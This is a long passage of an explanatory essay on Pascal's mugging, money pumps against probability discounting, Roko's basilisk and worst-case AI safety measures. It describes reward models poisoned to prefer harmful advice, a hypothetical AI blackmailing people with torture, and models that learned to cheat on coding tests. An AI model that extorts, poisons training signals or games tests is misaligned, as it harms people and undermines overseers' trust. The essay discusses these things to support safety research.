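Kaczmarek's principle stops the mugger from making up for an implausible story by promising to save more people, because past some point nobody could save that many without powers that most of us don't believe in. He doesn't claim that it prevents all exploitation, since the warlord might be lying too.

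If option 3 depends on a run of 66 heads, it resembles the warlord's offer, so the agent has to count it. The principle may be more useful for sorting actual s-risks. Factory farming on many planets fits most people's picture of the world, while a catastrophe that requires magic does not. (Kaczmarek notes the similarity to Martin Smith's idea of ignoring abnormal outcomes, but he reads Smith as allowing people to turn down the warlord.)

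### Threats respond to incentives

Paying people who make threats can lead to more threats, because it gives others a reason to make them, whereas paying to deflect an asteroid doesn't make an impact more likely. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 post, one reader objected that anyone could control an agent who took such threats seriously, and that "once word gets around" no acceptable outcomes would remain. Another point made in the same exchange was that a mugger with real powers would do better to exaggerate them and ask for ten dollars instead of five.

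A known policy of refusal can prevent threats. Suppose each payment costs one unit and fully prevents the harm, while each refusal leads to ten units of suffering in expectation. Considered alone, each threat seems worth paying off. But suppose a reputation for paying attracts 1,000 threats, and a reputation for refusing attracts only 20. The agent who pays loses 1,000 units, while the agent who refuses expects to lose 200.

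This depends on the threateners wanting something and thinking ahead. If all 1,000 would make their threats regardless, refusing leads to 10,000 units of suffering. Refusal also deters people only if they know about the policy and believe it. Once someone has made a threat, refusing can discourage only later ones. Whether an agent should still refuse at that point is a harder question. It also arises for threats between agents who never communicate and can only predict each other's behaviour.

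Very large threats weaken the argument from incentives. If each refusal leads to a billion units of suffering in expectation, a policy of refusal must reduce the number of threats by a factor of more than a billion to be worthwhile. When *a* is below 1, a single mugger who doesn't care about incentives can raise *N* until the expected harm from refusing him outweighs all the policy's benefits. Incentives are a good reason not to pay ordinary blackmailers, but we still need a reason to consider larger claims less probable.

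### A money pump against discounters

Agents who ignore small probabilities have a different weakness. A money pump is a series of trades in which an agent follows their own preferences at every step but is certain to end up with a loss. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that agents who ignore small probabilities are vulnerable to one because they violate an axiom called independence. According to this axiom, if one prospect is better than another, a gamble with a given chance of the first is better than a gamble with the same chance of the second, provided the rest of the gamble is the same.

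Here is a version with a threshold of 1 in 10, chosen to keep the numbers simple:

1. The agent has a plan that prevents 100 units of suffering if a certain event happens and nothing otherwise. The event has a 1 in 5 chance.
2. A trader offers to lock in the plan for a fee of one unit.
3. If the agent declines and the event happens, the trader will offer to exchange the guaranteed 100 units for a 2 in 5 chance of preventing 1,000.

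The agent knows this from the start and can predict that it will accept the exchange, because a 2 in 5 chance is above the threshold and 400 expected units are better than 100. Declining the fee would therefore leave it with a 2 in 25 chance of preventing 1,000 units, which it counts as nothing because that chance is below the threshold.

| Plan | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't | Value to the discounter |
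|---|---|---|---|
| Decline both offers | Prevents 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Pay the fee | Prevents 100, minus 1 | −1 | 19 |
| Decline the fee, accept the exchange | 2 in 5 chance of preventing 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays the fee, and the result is one unit worse than if the agent had declined both offers, whether or not the event happens. Someone who maximised expected value would decline the fee and accept the exchange, which prevents 80 units in expectation.

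The same argument works with a realistic threshold, such as Buffon's 1 in 10,000. If the event had a 1 in 5,000 chance and the plan could prevent a million units, a simple discounter would accept a loss of up to 200 units to lock in the plan, provided the trader would later offer a 2 in 5 chance of preventing ten million. According to Kosonen, the main forms of discounting, including tail discounting, all violate independence in such cases.

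### Ways to avoid the loss

The agent could avoid this pump by ignoring future offers, because they would then compare 20 units with 19 and decline the fee. But the trader could reverse the trades. Suppose the agent starts with the 2 in 25 chance of preventing 1,000 units, which they regard as worthless. They pay one unit to replace it with the 1 in 5 chance of preventing 100. If the event happens, the trader offers the 2 in 5 chance of preventing 1,000, and they accept, so they have paid one unit for the plan they started with.

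A more promising approach is to make a plan and stick to it. The agent declines to pay the fee, resolves to decline the exchange too, and keeps the guaranteed 100 units if the event happens. Kosonen accepts that this seems reasonable here, but describes another case where the same resolution would be disastrous.

In this case, the event again has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the agent faces a 49% chance of a horrific outcome and a 51% chance of a trivial benefit, but can exchange this gamble for a guarantee that nothing happens. If it doesn't, the agent gets the trivial benefit. The initial chance of the horrific outcome is 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098, just below the threshold of 0.1, so the agent ignores it and prefers a plan that keeps the gamble. But if the event happens, the chance rises to 49% and the agent wants the exchange. To stick to the plan, the agent would have to accept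 a 49% chance of the horrific outcome for a trivial benefit, however bad that outcome is.

An agent who doesn't make such resolutions will pay the trader to make the safe exchange unavailable, because they currently prefer the gamble and know that they would later choose the exchange. Kosonen considers this irrational even apart from the money. The result is especially bad for anyone who wants to prevent extreme suffering, because the agent pays to give up a way of avoiding it.

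Kosonen also considers rules about which plans to avoid. One forbids choices that may lead to a plan the agent would not pick if they could commit to any plan at the start. This rule does not help in the first money pump, because paying and declining both lead to such plans.

A narrower rule forbids paying for something one could keep for free. This blocks the original pump but leaves the agent with the plan they consider worthless. But suppose the agent starts with that plan, and the trader offers to sell them the 1 in 5 chance of preventing 100 units. The trader charges one unit if the deal includes the later exchange and two units if it doesn't. The agent pays two because they know the cheaper deal would lead back to the worthless plan.

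Another rule forbids paying more for a plan that is available for less. This solves the case with two prices, but the trader can get around it by slightly changing the probability in the more expensive plan, so the plans are no longer identical.

A discounter might reply that the free plan was never available, because they knew they would accept the exchange. Kosonen answers that the argument is about their preferences, and that with different preferences they could have kept the plan without paying.

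A simpler money pump uses the threshold itself. Suppose an agent with Buffon's threshold has a chance just below 1 in 10,000 of preventing ten billion units of suffering. The agent ignores this chance, but would accept up to a million units of suffering to raise it to exactly 1 in 10,000. Kosonen finds this pump less worrying because the agent at least gets a slightly higher probability in return. Giving less weight to probabilities just above the threshold would make the agent accept less suffering, but the trader could offset this by increasing the amount to be prevented.

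### Comparing the two kinds of exploitation

Agents who set no limit on value can also do extremely badly by following their preferences. In one of Kosonen's dialogues, Satan offers Pascal a bet on a biased coin. If it lands heads, Satan will create a thousand googolplex happy planets like Earth. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, after which Satan will return with the same offer. Even if humanity accepts all 20 million offers over the next billion years, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts, the coin lands tails, and he still thinks he made the right choice.

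Pascal's preferences are consistent in this story. He knew he would almost certainly lose and judged the small chance of winning worth it. The case is an objection to his view only if we find that judgement absurd. The first money pump doesn't depend on such a reaction, since the discounter can see that another series of choices would have been better whatever happened. The pump is stronger evidence that the agent's own preferences conflict, although someone could still deny that rational agents must satisfy independence.

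Unlimited disvalue can also lead to guaranteed losses. Kosonen notes that agents with unbounded utilities violate versions of independence for prospects with infinitely many outcomes, which makes them vulnerable to other money pumps. For example, such agents rank lottery W from Russell's proof as worse than any finite number of victims. Suppose someone runs an independent lottery with the same odds, announces the result and offers to replace W with that result plus one extra victim. The agents will always accept, so they exchange W for a lottery with the same odds and one more victim. Unlike the pump against discounters, which works with ordinary finite amounts, this one requires a lottery with no largest outcome.

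In practice, a mugger could be much more dangerous than a trader. If *a* is below 1, the mugger can take everything the agent owns just by talking. The trader has to know the agent's threshold, arrange an event with the right probability and convince the agent that the later offer will come, and even then the fee can't exceed what the plan is worth to the agent. But good reasons to disbelieve large claims can protect someone from the mugger without changing their values or their decision rule. Those reasons wouldn't protect a discounter from the trader, because the probabilities in that pump can come from dice.

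## Acausal blackmail and Roko's basilisk

Pascal's mugger speaks to his victim, but some writers have asked whether a threat could work between agents who never communicate, even if one acts before the other exists. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did too little to create it. It is named after a legendary serpent that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument is supposed to put a person in danger.

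### Choosing in the light of a prediction

The reasoning behind the basilisk comes from work on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players must each cooperate or defect without communicating. The article *Roko's basilisk* on LessWrong, the online forum where the thought experiment first appeared, describes a version in which each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Under causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their effects, both players should therefore defect, and they end up with $1 each.

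Now suppose the players know they are exact copies of each other. They will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks better even though neither choice causes the other. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because doing so is good evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, which also takes such connections into account, and the cryptographer Wei Dai developed updateless decision theory. In the most popular version of Dai's theory, an agent chooses the best policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, instead of the best single act.

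LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines acausal trade as a situation in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they may have no direct evidence that the other exists. Alignment Forum's *Acausal Trade* suggests they might do this by knowing each other's source code or by having similar minds. The idea also appears in a footnote to Baumann's typology of s-risks. He sets aside suffering in regions we can't reach, but notes that on some decision theories we might still affect it if our decisions are correlated with decisions made there.

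A threat could use the same kind of connection. LessWrong's article describes a hypothetical case in which Alice lives before a program called Bob exists. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that he will exist, so she seems to have a reason to leave the money even though Bob hasn't done anything yet.

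### What Roko argued

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko applied this reasoning to AI. He was writing about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would pursue human goals in a way that allows for moral progress. His argument was dense and continued in the comments, but its main steps were roughly these:

1. People may one day build a superintelligent AI that pursues humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.
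2. This AI would prefer to have existed sooner, because it could then have prevented more deaths and lowered the risk of a global catastrophe.
3. Some people alive now could speed up its creation by donating more, and they would donate more if they expected punishment for holding back.
4. These people can predict the AI's policy well enough for it to influence them before the AI exists.
5. The AI would therefore adopt, and carry out, a policy of punishing people who knew about the risks but did not donate all their disposable income.
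6. People who have thought about this argument are in more danger than others, because they are better able to predict the AI.

If this is right, people who ignore the problem would enjoy the good future, while the less generous half of those who tried to help might find it "a living hell". Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with these goals. He also suggested that donors could escape by buying a lottery ticket and committing to donate the winnings. He thought some version of the donor would win under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

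### The ban and the retellings

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and the discussion, and banned the topic. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, which is critical of the forum, quotes him as writing in the deletion notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had reported that someone at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, was having nightmares about the possibility.

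The ban lasted about five years, made the argument famous, and left outsiders to explain it, some of whom got important points wrong. The most common error is to say that LessWrong users believed the argument. Rob Bensinger, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015), writes that other commenters promptly rejected it. RationalWiki reports that some of them complained that reading the post had put them in greater danger. Neither account is neutral, but they could both be true, since a few readers may have been frightened even if most didn't believe the argument. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion from 2014, users mostly joked about the basilisk or criticised the ban, but by then people who had taken the idea seriously had good reason to keep quiet.

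Bensinger points out that Roko was arguing against building the AI, so it is another error to say he was trying to frighten people into donating. When a commenter said that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. His lottery scheme complicates this a little, since he offered it as a way for existing donors to protect themselves, but it was not an appeal for funds. Bensinger also notes that websites describe the basilisk as an argument "used" to solicit donations but give no example of anyone using it that way.

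Many people also inferred from the ban that Yudkowsky thought the argument was sound. Years later, he said that the idea of a benevolent AI torturing people who hadn't helped it had never seemed plausible to him, but that he had feared some unknown variant might work. The misreading was understandable given that delay and his original comment that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a greater motive for blackmail. He has since called the deletion "a huge mistake".

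(Roko wasn't the first to discuss the general idea either. RationalWiki traces "acausal blackmail" to a post that Stuart Armstrong wrote in March 2010, after Yudkowsky had described the problem at a workshop.)

### Whether the AI would carry out the punishment

The weakest steps are the fourth and fifth. By the time the AI exists, people have already donated or not, and punishing them cannot change that. An AI that follows causal decision theory would therefore consider punishment a waste of resources. An AI that follows evidential decision theory would reach the same conclusion once it knew who had donated, because its choice would give it no new evidence about theirs. Roko wrote that the AI might have "precommitted", but a commitment it makes after people have decided whether to donate cannot cause any of them to donate.

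This objection fails if the AI follows a theory like updateless decision theory, because it might then carry out a policy that influenced people who predicted it. But the policy must really have influenced them. Let *b* be the value of a donation to the AI and *c* the cost of punishing someone. Let *g*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a person donates if the AI's policy is to punish, and *g*<sub>0</sub> the probability if it is not. The policy is worth

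*b*(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>0</sub>) − *c*(1 − *g*<sub>1</sub>)

to the AI. Suppose that *b* is 100 and *c* is 1. If people can tell a punishing AI from a harmless one, so that 50% donate in the first case and 10% in the second, the policy is worth 39.5. If 30% donate in both cases, because their fear comes from a blog post and would be the same whatever the AI was like, the policy is worth −0.7. No decision theory then gives the AI a reason to punish anyone.

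Yudkowsky made a similar point on Reddit in 2014. He argued that an AI that wanted donations would much prefer people to believe in the punishment without having to carry it out. To rule out this bluff, a person would need very detailed knowledge of the AI, as Alice has of Bob. He thought nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they tried to be.

Under the formula, however, even a slight connection between the AI's policy and people's behaviour makes punishment worthwhile if it takes very few resources. In the example with 30%, a difference of 0.7 percentage points would be enough. A defender of the basilisk could say that careful human reasoning about rational agents tracks what such agents do at least that well. But the reasoning would have to make people more likely to donate because the AI will in fact punish them, and people who disagree about whether a rational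 AI would punish anyone are poorly placed to detect whether it will.

Yudkowsky also said that a benevolent AI would not use torture, because torture conflicts with the human values it is meant to serve. Roko had anticipated this, writing that the punishment would be unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". He might be right if the AI only maximised expected welfare and the threat would save many lives, but people could choose not to build an AI like that. Yudkowsky's reply holds under any decision theory, although it doesn't cover an AI that is indifferent to human values.

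### Refusing to be blackmailed

A target can also remove the AI's motive for blackmail by refusing to ever give in, because the AI gains nothing by threatening someone it predicts will refuse. In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky said there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which agents accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail.

He later illustrated the idea with a game in which two players divide $10. If someone demands $6 and would otherwise leave both players with nothing, he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so it does no better than asking for a fair share. A blackmailer's fair share is nothing, so the same reasoning suggests never paying. (Yudkowsky was discussing agents who race to commit themselves first, not the basilisk.)

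Refusal has to be very reliable when punishment takes few resources. With the values of *b* and *c* above, and if nobody would donate without the threat, the AI gains from the policy as long as more than 1 person in 101 gives in. One person's refusal then protects them only if the AI can identify those who refuse and has no reason to punish them. If it must treat everyone alike, it might punish them anyway to influence the others.

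Unlike the objection about knowledge, this reply depends on the target's decision theory. If the AI really had the policy and the target knew it, causal decision theory would give the target an ordinary reason to donate, because donating would cause the AI to spare them. They could refuse only if they had bound themselves in advance or cared about their reputation. Someone who follows updateless decision theory can refuse because refusing is the better policy. David Auerbach's 2014 article in *Slate* was therefore partly wrong to describe the basilisk as a danger only to people who accepted the theories behind it. The AI needs an unusual decision theory to carry out the threat, but the target can fear the threat without accepting such a theory, and may have to accept one to resist it.

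Nobody has proved that refusal is always the right policy. According to LessWrong, updateless decision theory is not fully formalised, nobody has precisely defined an equilibrium without blackmail, and nobody has formally shown that theories of this kind do give in to blackmail. If people can commit to refusing, the AI could also commit to punishing them anyway, and it is unclear whose commitment should come first when neither side can observe the other.

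### Rival demands

There is also no particular reason to worry about Roko's AI instead of some other one. In the online discussion *Let me introduce Orphan's Basilisk*, someone responds to a parody of the argument in which the AI is called Steve. They imagine an equally probable Anti-Steve who rewards people for eternity for knowing about the parody, so the two absurd possibilities cancel out. This is the many muggers reply again, and it holds under any decision theory.

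As with the mugger, the cancellation may not be exact. An AI has more reason to reward people for helping to create it than for getting in the way, so demands for help are probably more common than demands for obstruction. But a donor still wouldn't know which AI to help. Suppose people will build exactly one of ten equally likely AIs, and each would punish everyone who hadn't given all their money to its project. Giving everything to one project would lower the chance of punishment only from 100% to 90%. The donor might also increase the danger to other people by funding an AI that uses torture.

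The AI might exist long after the donors have died, in which case it could punish only simulations of them. RationalWiki objects that the threat is pointless if people don't regard a simulation as themselves, and that an accurate copy would need information that no longer exists. These objections counter an appeal to self-interest, but they are less persuasive to someone who wants to prevent suffering in general, because an inaccurate copy might still be able to suffer.

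### A harm and a probability without evidence

The basilisk resembles other s-risk arguments in outline, since an unlikely but terrible outcome is supposed to outweigh ordinary concerns. But many s-risk scenarios extrapolate from something that has happened, such as factory farming. Option 3 has no precedent, but its probability and the suffering at stake are known. In the basilisk argument, the punishment can be as severe as anyone can imagine, and nothing observed so far helps to estimate its probability.

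Roko once put the probability of the potential harm to himself at "more like 1/500" when explaining why he wished he had never learned about these ideas, but he did not say how he had arrived at that figure. In the discussion of Orphan's Basilisk, a reader repeats 1 in 500 as the chance that the basilisk will be the AI that people create, which is a different claim. If we took the figure at face value and supposed a million units of suffering, the expected suffering would be 2,000 units, twice as much as in option 2. At a probability of 10<sup>−20</sup>, it would be 10<sup>−14</sup> units. The whole case for acting depends on which probability we choose, and it is as easy to write down one as the other.

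The argument also discourages investigation, the usual remedy for ignorance. Astronomers can study an asteroid without making it more likely to hit Earth. If the basilisk argument were right, studying the AI closely enough to predict it would be what gave it a motive to threaten anyone. Yudkowsky therefore advised against thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. In 2014 he said he was withholding further objections in case someone found a way around the one he had described. Such secrecy may be prudent for a real hazard, but it prevents others from checking the argument, and an expected value calculation gives no way to distinguish a danger that nobody is allowed to examine from an invented one. The only harm for which there is any evidence is the distress of people who read about the idea, and most of that evidence is second-hand.

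### Ordinary extortion

Threats between agents in contact don't have these problems. A kidnapper exists when the ransom is due and can prove that he holds a hostage. If the family refuses to pay, he may gain by harming the hostage, because future victims will hear about it. Even causal decision theory can recommend carrying out the threat. The same would be true if a group publicly promised today to build an AI that punished its opponents. People would know about the threat and could judge the group's resources and sincerity in the usual ways.

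Baumann includes threats of this kind among agential s-risks. In an escalating war, one side might threaten to bring about the worst outcome it can to make the other yield. History contains no threat on an astronomical scale, but it contains many of the ingredients for one, including atrocities against hated groups and leaders such as Hitler and Stalin, whose cruelty killed millions of people. Baumann adds that extreme conflict tends to strengthen sadism, hatred and the desire for revenge.

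In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann says that large-scale threats are very unlikely to materialise, but he gives no figure. We should generally expect the probability to be lower than the chance that someone makes such a threat, because an extortionist who gets what he wants has no need to carry it out. Baumann also notes that our models of future suffering are especially uncertain. This could leave room for Pascalian wagers, or it could even out the expected suffering in different scenarios, and he finds the overall effect unclear.

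Future AI systems might resemble Alice and Bob more than any human does. Yudkowsky thinks two AI agents that know each other well enough might be able to cooperate confidently in a prisoner's dilemma. The same knowledge could make threats between them more credible, because an agent that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat even when doing so harms its own interests.

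## Worst-case AI safety without fanatical premises

Arguments for preventing the worst AI outcomes can easily slide towards option 3. When someone doubts the probability of a scenario, its defenders can reply that the future is vast enough for even a tiny chance to matter. One way to avoid this is to ask whether the work would still be worthwhile if nothing after this century counted. A case of that kind has to meet four conditions:

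- Someone can describe the steps by which familiar faults or motives would lead to the outcome.
- Some evidence bears on how likely those steps are, beyond the fact that nobody has ruled them out.
- Some measure would plausibly make the outcome less likely or less bad.
- The measure costs little enough for moderate stakes to justify it, such as harm to people alive this century.

Neither Pascal's mugger nor Roko's basilisk provides evidence. Option 3 meets the first three conditions by stipulation but fails the last. If its catastrophe contained a billion units of suffering instead of 10<sup>24</sup>, removing the risk would prevent only 10<sup>−11</sup> expected units. The conditions apply to one kind of argument and don't rank every prospect, so people can use them whatever they think of fanaticism.

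### Preventing a reversed objective

The OpenAI accident that DiGiovanni cites as a precedent began with an ordinary programming mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes the accident, which happened while researchers were training a language model to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone. Human labellers chose the best of several continuations. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices and scored each continuation, and the researchers trained the language model to produce continuations that scored highly. To keep the text natural, they also penalised the language model for drifting from its original way of writing.

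In the ideal result of such training, the probability of a continuation *y* after a passage *x* is proportional to

*ρ*(*y*|*x*) × *e*<sup>*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*</sup>

Here *ρ* is the original model's probability, *r* is the score and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model would produce two continuations equally often, and they score 1 and −1. If *β* is 0.5, training makes the better one about 55 (*e*<sup>4</sup>) times as likely as the worse one.

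Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote good English while pursuing bad aims. In effect, *r* became −*r* and the rest of the formula stayed the same, so the worse continuation was now 55 times as likely. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even after innocent openings. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

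The accident is good evidence that the mechanism is real. We can infer much less from it about probability, because it is one known case among an unknown number of training runs, and anyone who read a page of the output would have seen the problem. A reversal could cause a catastrophe only if it went unnoticed in a system that could do great damage and resist correction.

Prevention seems to take little effort. The researchers suggested letting any labeller stop a training run that was going wrong, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull an Andon cord to stop the production line. A developer could also have the reward model score a set of answers whose correct ranking is known, and halt training automatically if the model reverses it.

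Recent work suggests that such a check would be more reliable than a general benchmark. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained two open reward models to prefer harmful advice, using 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance with the harmful answer labelled as better. Before this training, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer in their tests. Afterwards, in the seven fields it had not been trained on, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs when trained on medicine and 97% when trained on finance.

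Its overall score on a standard benchmark fell only from 83.8 to about 79, still above the other reward model's score before any tampering. Someone who looked only at that figure could easily miss the change. But the reversal was far from complete. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, it scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training.

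Other research tries to make training tolerate mistaken labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that estimates how likely each human judgement is to have been reversed and adjusts for it. This could help with scattered errors, but probably not with a bug that reversed every label, because the data would then look like a sincere preference for the opposite.

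### Making small faults fail safely

A designer could choose an objective whose opposite is not terrible, instead of trying to catch every reversal. If a warehouse system gets one point for each parcel it delivers, the reversed system delivers nothing. Reversing a system that aims at human welfare could be much worse, because its objective covers everything that can make a life go badly.

The OpenAI model went so wrong partly because the labellers had given explicit text the lowest scores. The researchers could have set a minimum score, so that explicit text scored no lower than dull text. The reversed model would then have produced mostly dull text. But training would also have penalised the working model no more for explicit text than for dull text, so the researchers would have needed a separate filter to block explicit text.

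Another possibility is to add a decoy to the objective. Suppose the objective is *V* − 1,000*W*, where *V* is human welfare and *W* is the number of copies of some worthless object, such as a particular pattern of tiles. A system that works properly makes no patterns and loses nothing. A reversed system maximises 1,000*W* − *V*. If it can use each unit of resources either to lower welfare by one unit or to make one pattern, it gains a thousand times as much from the patterns and spends everything on them. It might still take resources that people need to live, but it would have little reason to torture anyone. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Yudkowsky considered a similar idea in "Separation from hyperexistential risk", an article about outcomes worse than extinction.

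The decoy works only if a fault reverses both terms together. The 2019 bug reversed the score but left the model's output close to natural language, so a fault can clearly reverse one part of an objective and not another. If only *V* changed sign, the system would avoid making tiles and lower welfare as far as it could.

Nobody seems to have tested a floor or a decoy for this purpose in an advanced system. It is also unclear how well either would work in language models, because their lasting goals, if any, may differ from the reward they receive in training.

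Puri and Prakash provide some evidence of how small the margin for error can become. In a control experiment, they trained the same reward model on a harmless preference for politer medical advice. The average gap between its scores for sound and harmful answers fell from 37 points to 3. The spread of the gaps also shrank, so the drop in points overstates the change, but the average still fell from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3. The model still preferred the sound answer about 90% of the time, so developers who monitor only the ranking would miss that a smaller error could now reverse its preference.

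### Redirecting threats

A threatener exploits what an AI system correctly values, so better checks on the system's objective do not protect it from threats. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that people who threaten the agent can target something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year.

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against him unless he leaves the market. Bob could give the agent a surrogate goal, making it care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her running the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money and is just as likely to get her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed. On a much larger scale, someone might threaten to waste computing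 power rather than threaten to use it to torture simulated minds. Unlike a policy of refusing every threat, a surrogate goal doesn't make Alice worse off.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could behave like Bob's agent. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and compared how often a model gave in to each. Simply instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly.

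A three-step method worked much better. The model first classifies whether a scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal. If it does, the model is prompted to rewrite the scenario with an ordinary threat instead. The model then responds to the rewritten version under a third prompt that does not mention surrogate goals. Keeping the steps separate matters because the model might be less likely to give in if the prompt revealed that the threat was harmless.

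Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples, matched the ordinary responses slightly better but had larger side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. Fine-tuning changed the models' behaviour by about 9% in these cases, while the three-step method changed it by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model.

These results are encouraging, but the task was narrow. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old by 2026, and they could only give in or refuse. In reality, a target might run its own advertisements, or a threat might draw in a third party, making it less clear what the matching response to a surrogate threat should be. The experiments also had no real Alice, so they could not show whether threateners would switch targets.

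Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* gives two reasons why a surrogate goal might not deflect threats. First, if Alice has already paid for most of the advertisements, they may cost her less to run than Bob realises, and she will still prefer to threaten to run them. Bob could make his agent give in more readily to threats to burn money, but he would then lose more disputes. Second, people infer what an agent values from what it does, but a surrogate goal is supposed to have no effect outside threats, so Alice may see no sign that the agent cares about it. Baumann suggests building AI systems whose goals other parties can inspect.

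In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably adopt methods like this without special effort, but worries that early decisions could rule it out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no human would be left to approve a surrogate goal.

Surrogate goals could also encourage larger demands. An agent that expects a failed negotiation to be harmless might demand 60% of a disputed resource instead of 50%, which would make conflict more likely with rivals that have no surrogate goals. DiGiovanni considers it an open question under exactly which conditions agents would accept such arrangements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports some early tests of whether models make commitments that rule out these arrangements, but says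 a lack of staff is holding the work back.

It is therefore clear how surrogate goals would work, and the method has been partly tested. There is weaker evidence for the probability of the threats they guard against. Extortion is common among people, but it is hard to infer from this how often powerful AI systems will threaten one another or carry out their threats.

### Reducing spite and cruelty

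A surrogate goal does not help against an agent that wants to cause harm for its own sake. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*) define spite as a preference for frustrating other agents' preferences as an end in itself, at least in some conditions. A spiteful AI might carry out threats that a self-interested one would drop.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* proposes to study how spite, sadism and similar traits arise in language models. If an AI ends up with the wrong goals, the organisation would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but would have no reason to keep people alive to hurt them. The organisation admits that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely.

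The best evidence for the mechanism comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned seven base models from three companies to show Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy.

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, instead strengthened internal features linked to these traits in a version of Llama 3.3. The model became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous, but its ability to understand what others feel stayed intact. This combination is worrying because an agent has to understand suffering to inflict it effectively.

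In humans, spite, psychopathy and sadism tend to occur together. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that the same might be true of AIs, so training against psychopathy or sadism might also reduce spite. However, Berg and Lulla found that antisocial traits in their model were partly separable, which is a reason for caution.

Flawed training does not inevitably make a model malicious. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. The models learned to cheat and also cheated on quite different tasks, but they did not become egregiously misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), later training removed most of the effect of early training data on the three traits, although the results for psychopathy were inconclusive.

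Researchers have tried several ways to prevent such traits. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to associate it with the request instead of making it a general habit. Developers then remove the request when they deploy the model. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which led early work on the technique, reports that Anthropic found it effective against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes a related proposal from the Anthropic Fellows programme to make a model's persona worse during training so that it turns out better afterwards.

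Developers could also watch for unwanted traits as they emerge. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) explains how to find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as harmlessness. The direction is the difference between the model's average activity across 150 examples with instructions to be harmless and its average across 150 examples with instructions to ignore safety. Movement along this direction during fine-tuning may provide a warning.

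Training models to compete with each other could also reinforce spite. In a game where one player's gain is always another's loss, a spiteful player and a self-interested one make the same moves, so they earn the same reward. The Center on Long-Term Risk has investigated whether training on such games produces spite but had not published the results as of its 2025 review. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning on other games made language models opportunistic, and it adapts another algorithm to encourage cooperation that rivals can't exploit.

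Developers can therefore create and partly suppress some malicious traits in present models. Whether these traits would last in far more capable systems, or lead those systems to cause large-scale suffering, is still conjecture.

### Safeguards for AI systems that might suffer

AI systems might also be the victims. A company could run millions of copies of a system without realising that it can suffer. As precautions, developers could limit the number of copies, avoid training methods that would be cruel if the system had feelings, and let it stop tasks that it describes as distressing.

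Letting a system stop is probably the cheapest of these measures, but it relies on the system's self-reports, which training can change. Limiting the number of copies doesn't depend on those reports but could be expensive. Suppose a company runs a million copies of one system, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such systems can suffer. The expected number of sufferers is up to 1,000, but the real number is probably zero and could be a million. Running more copies would not reveal which is true.

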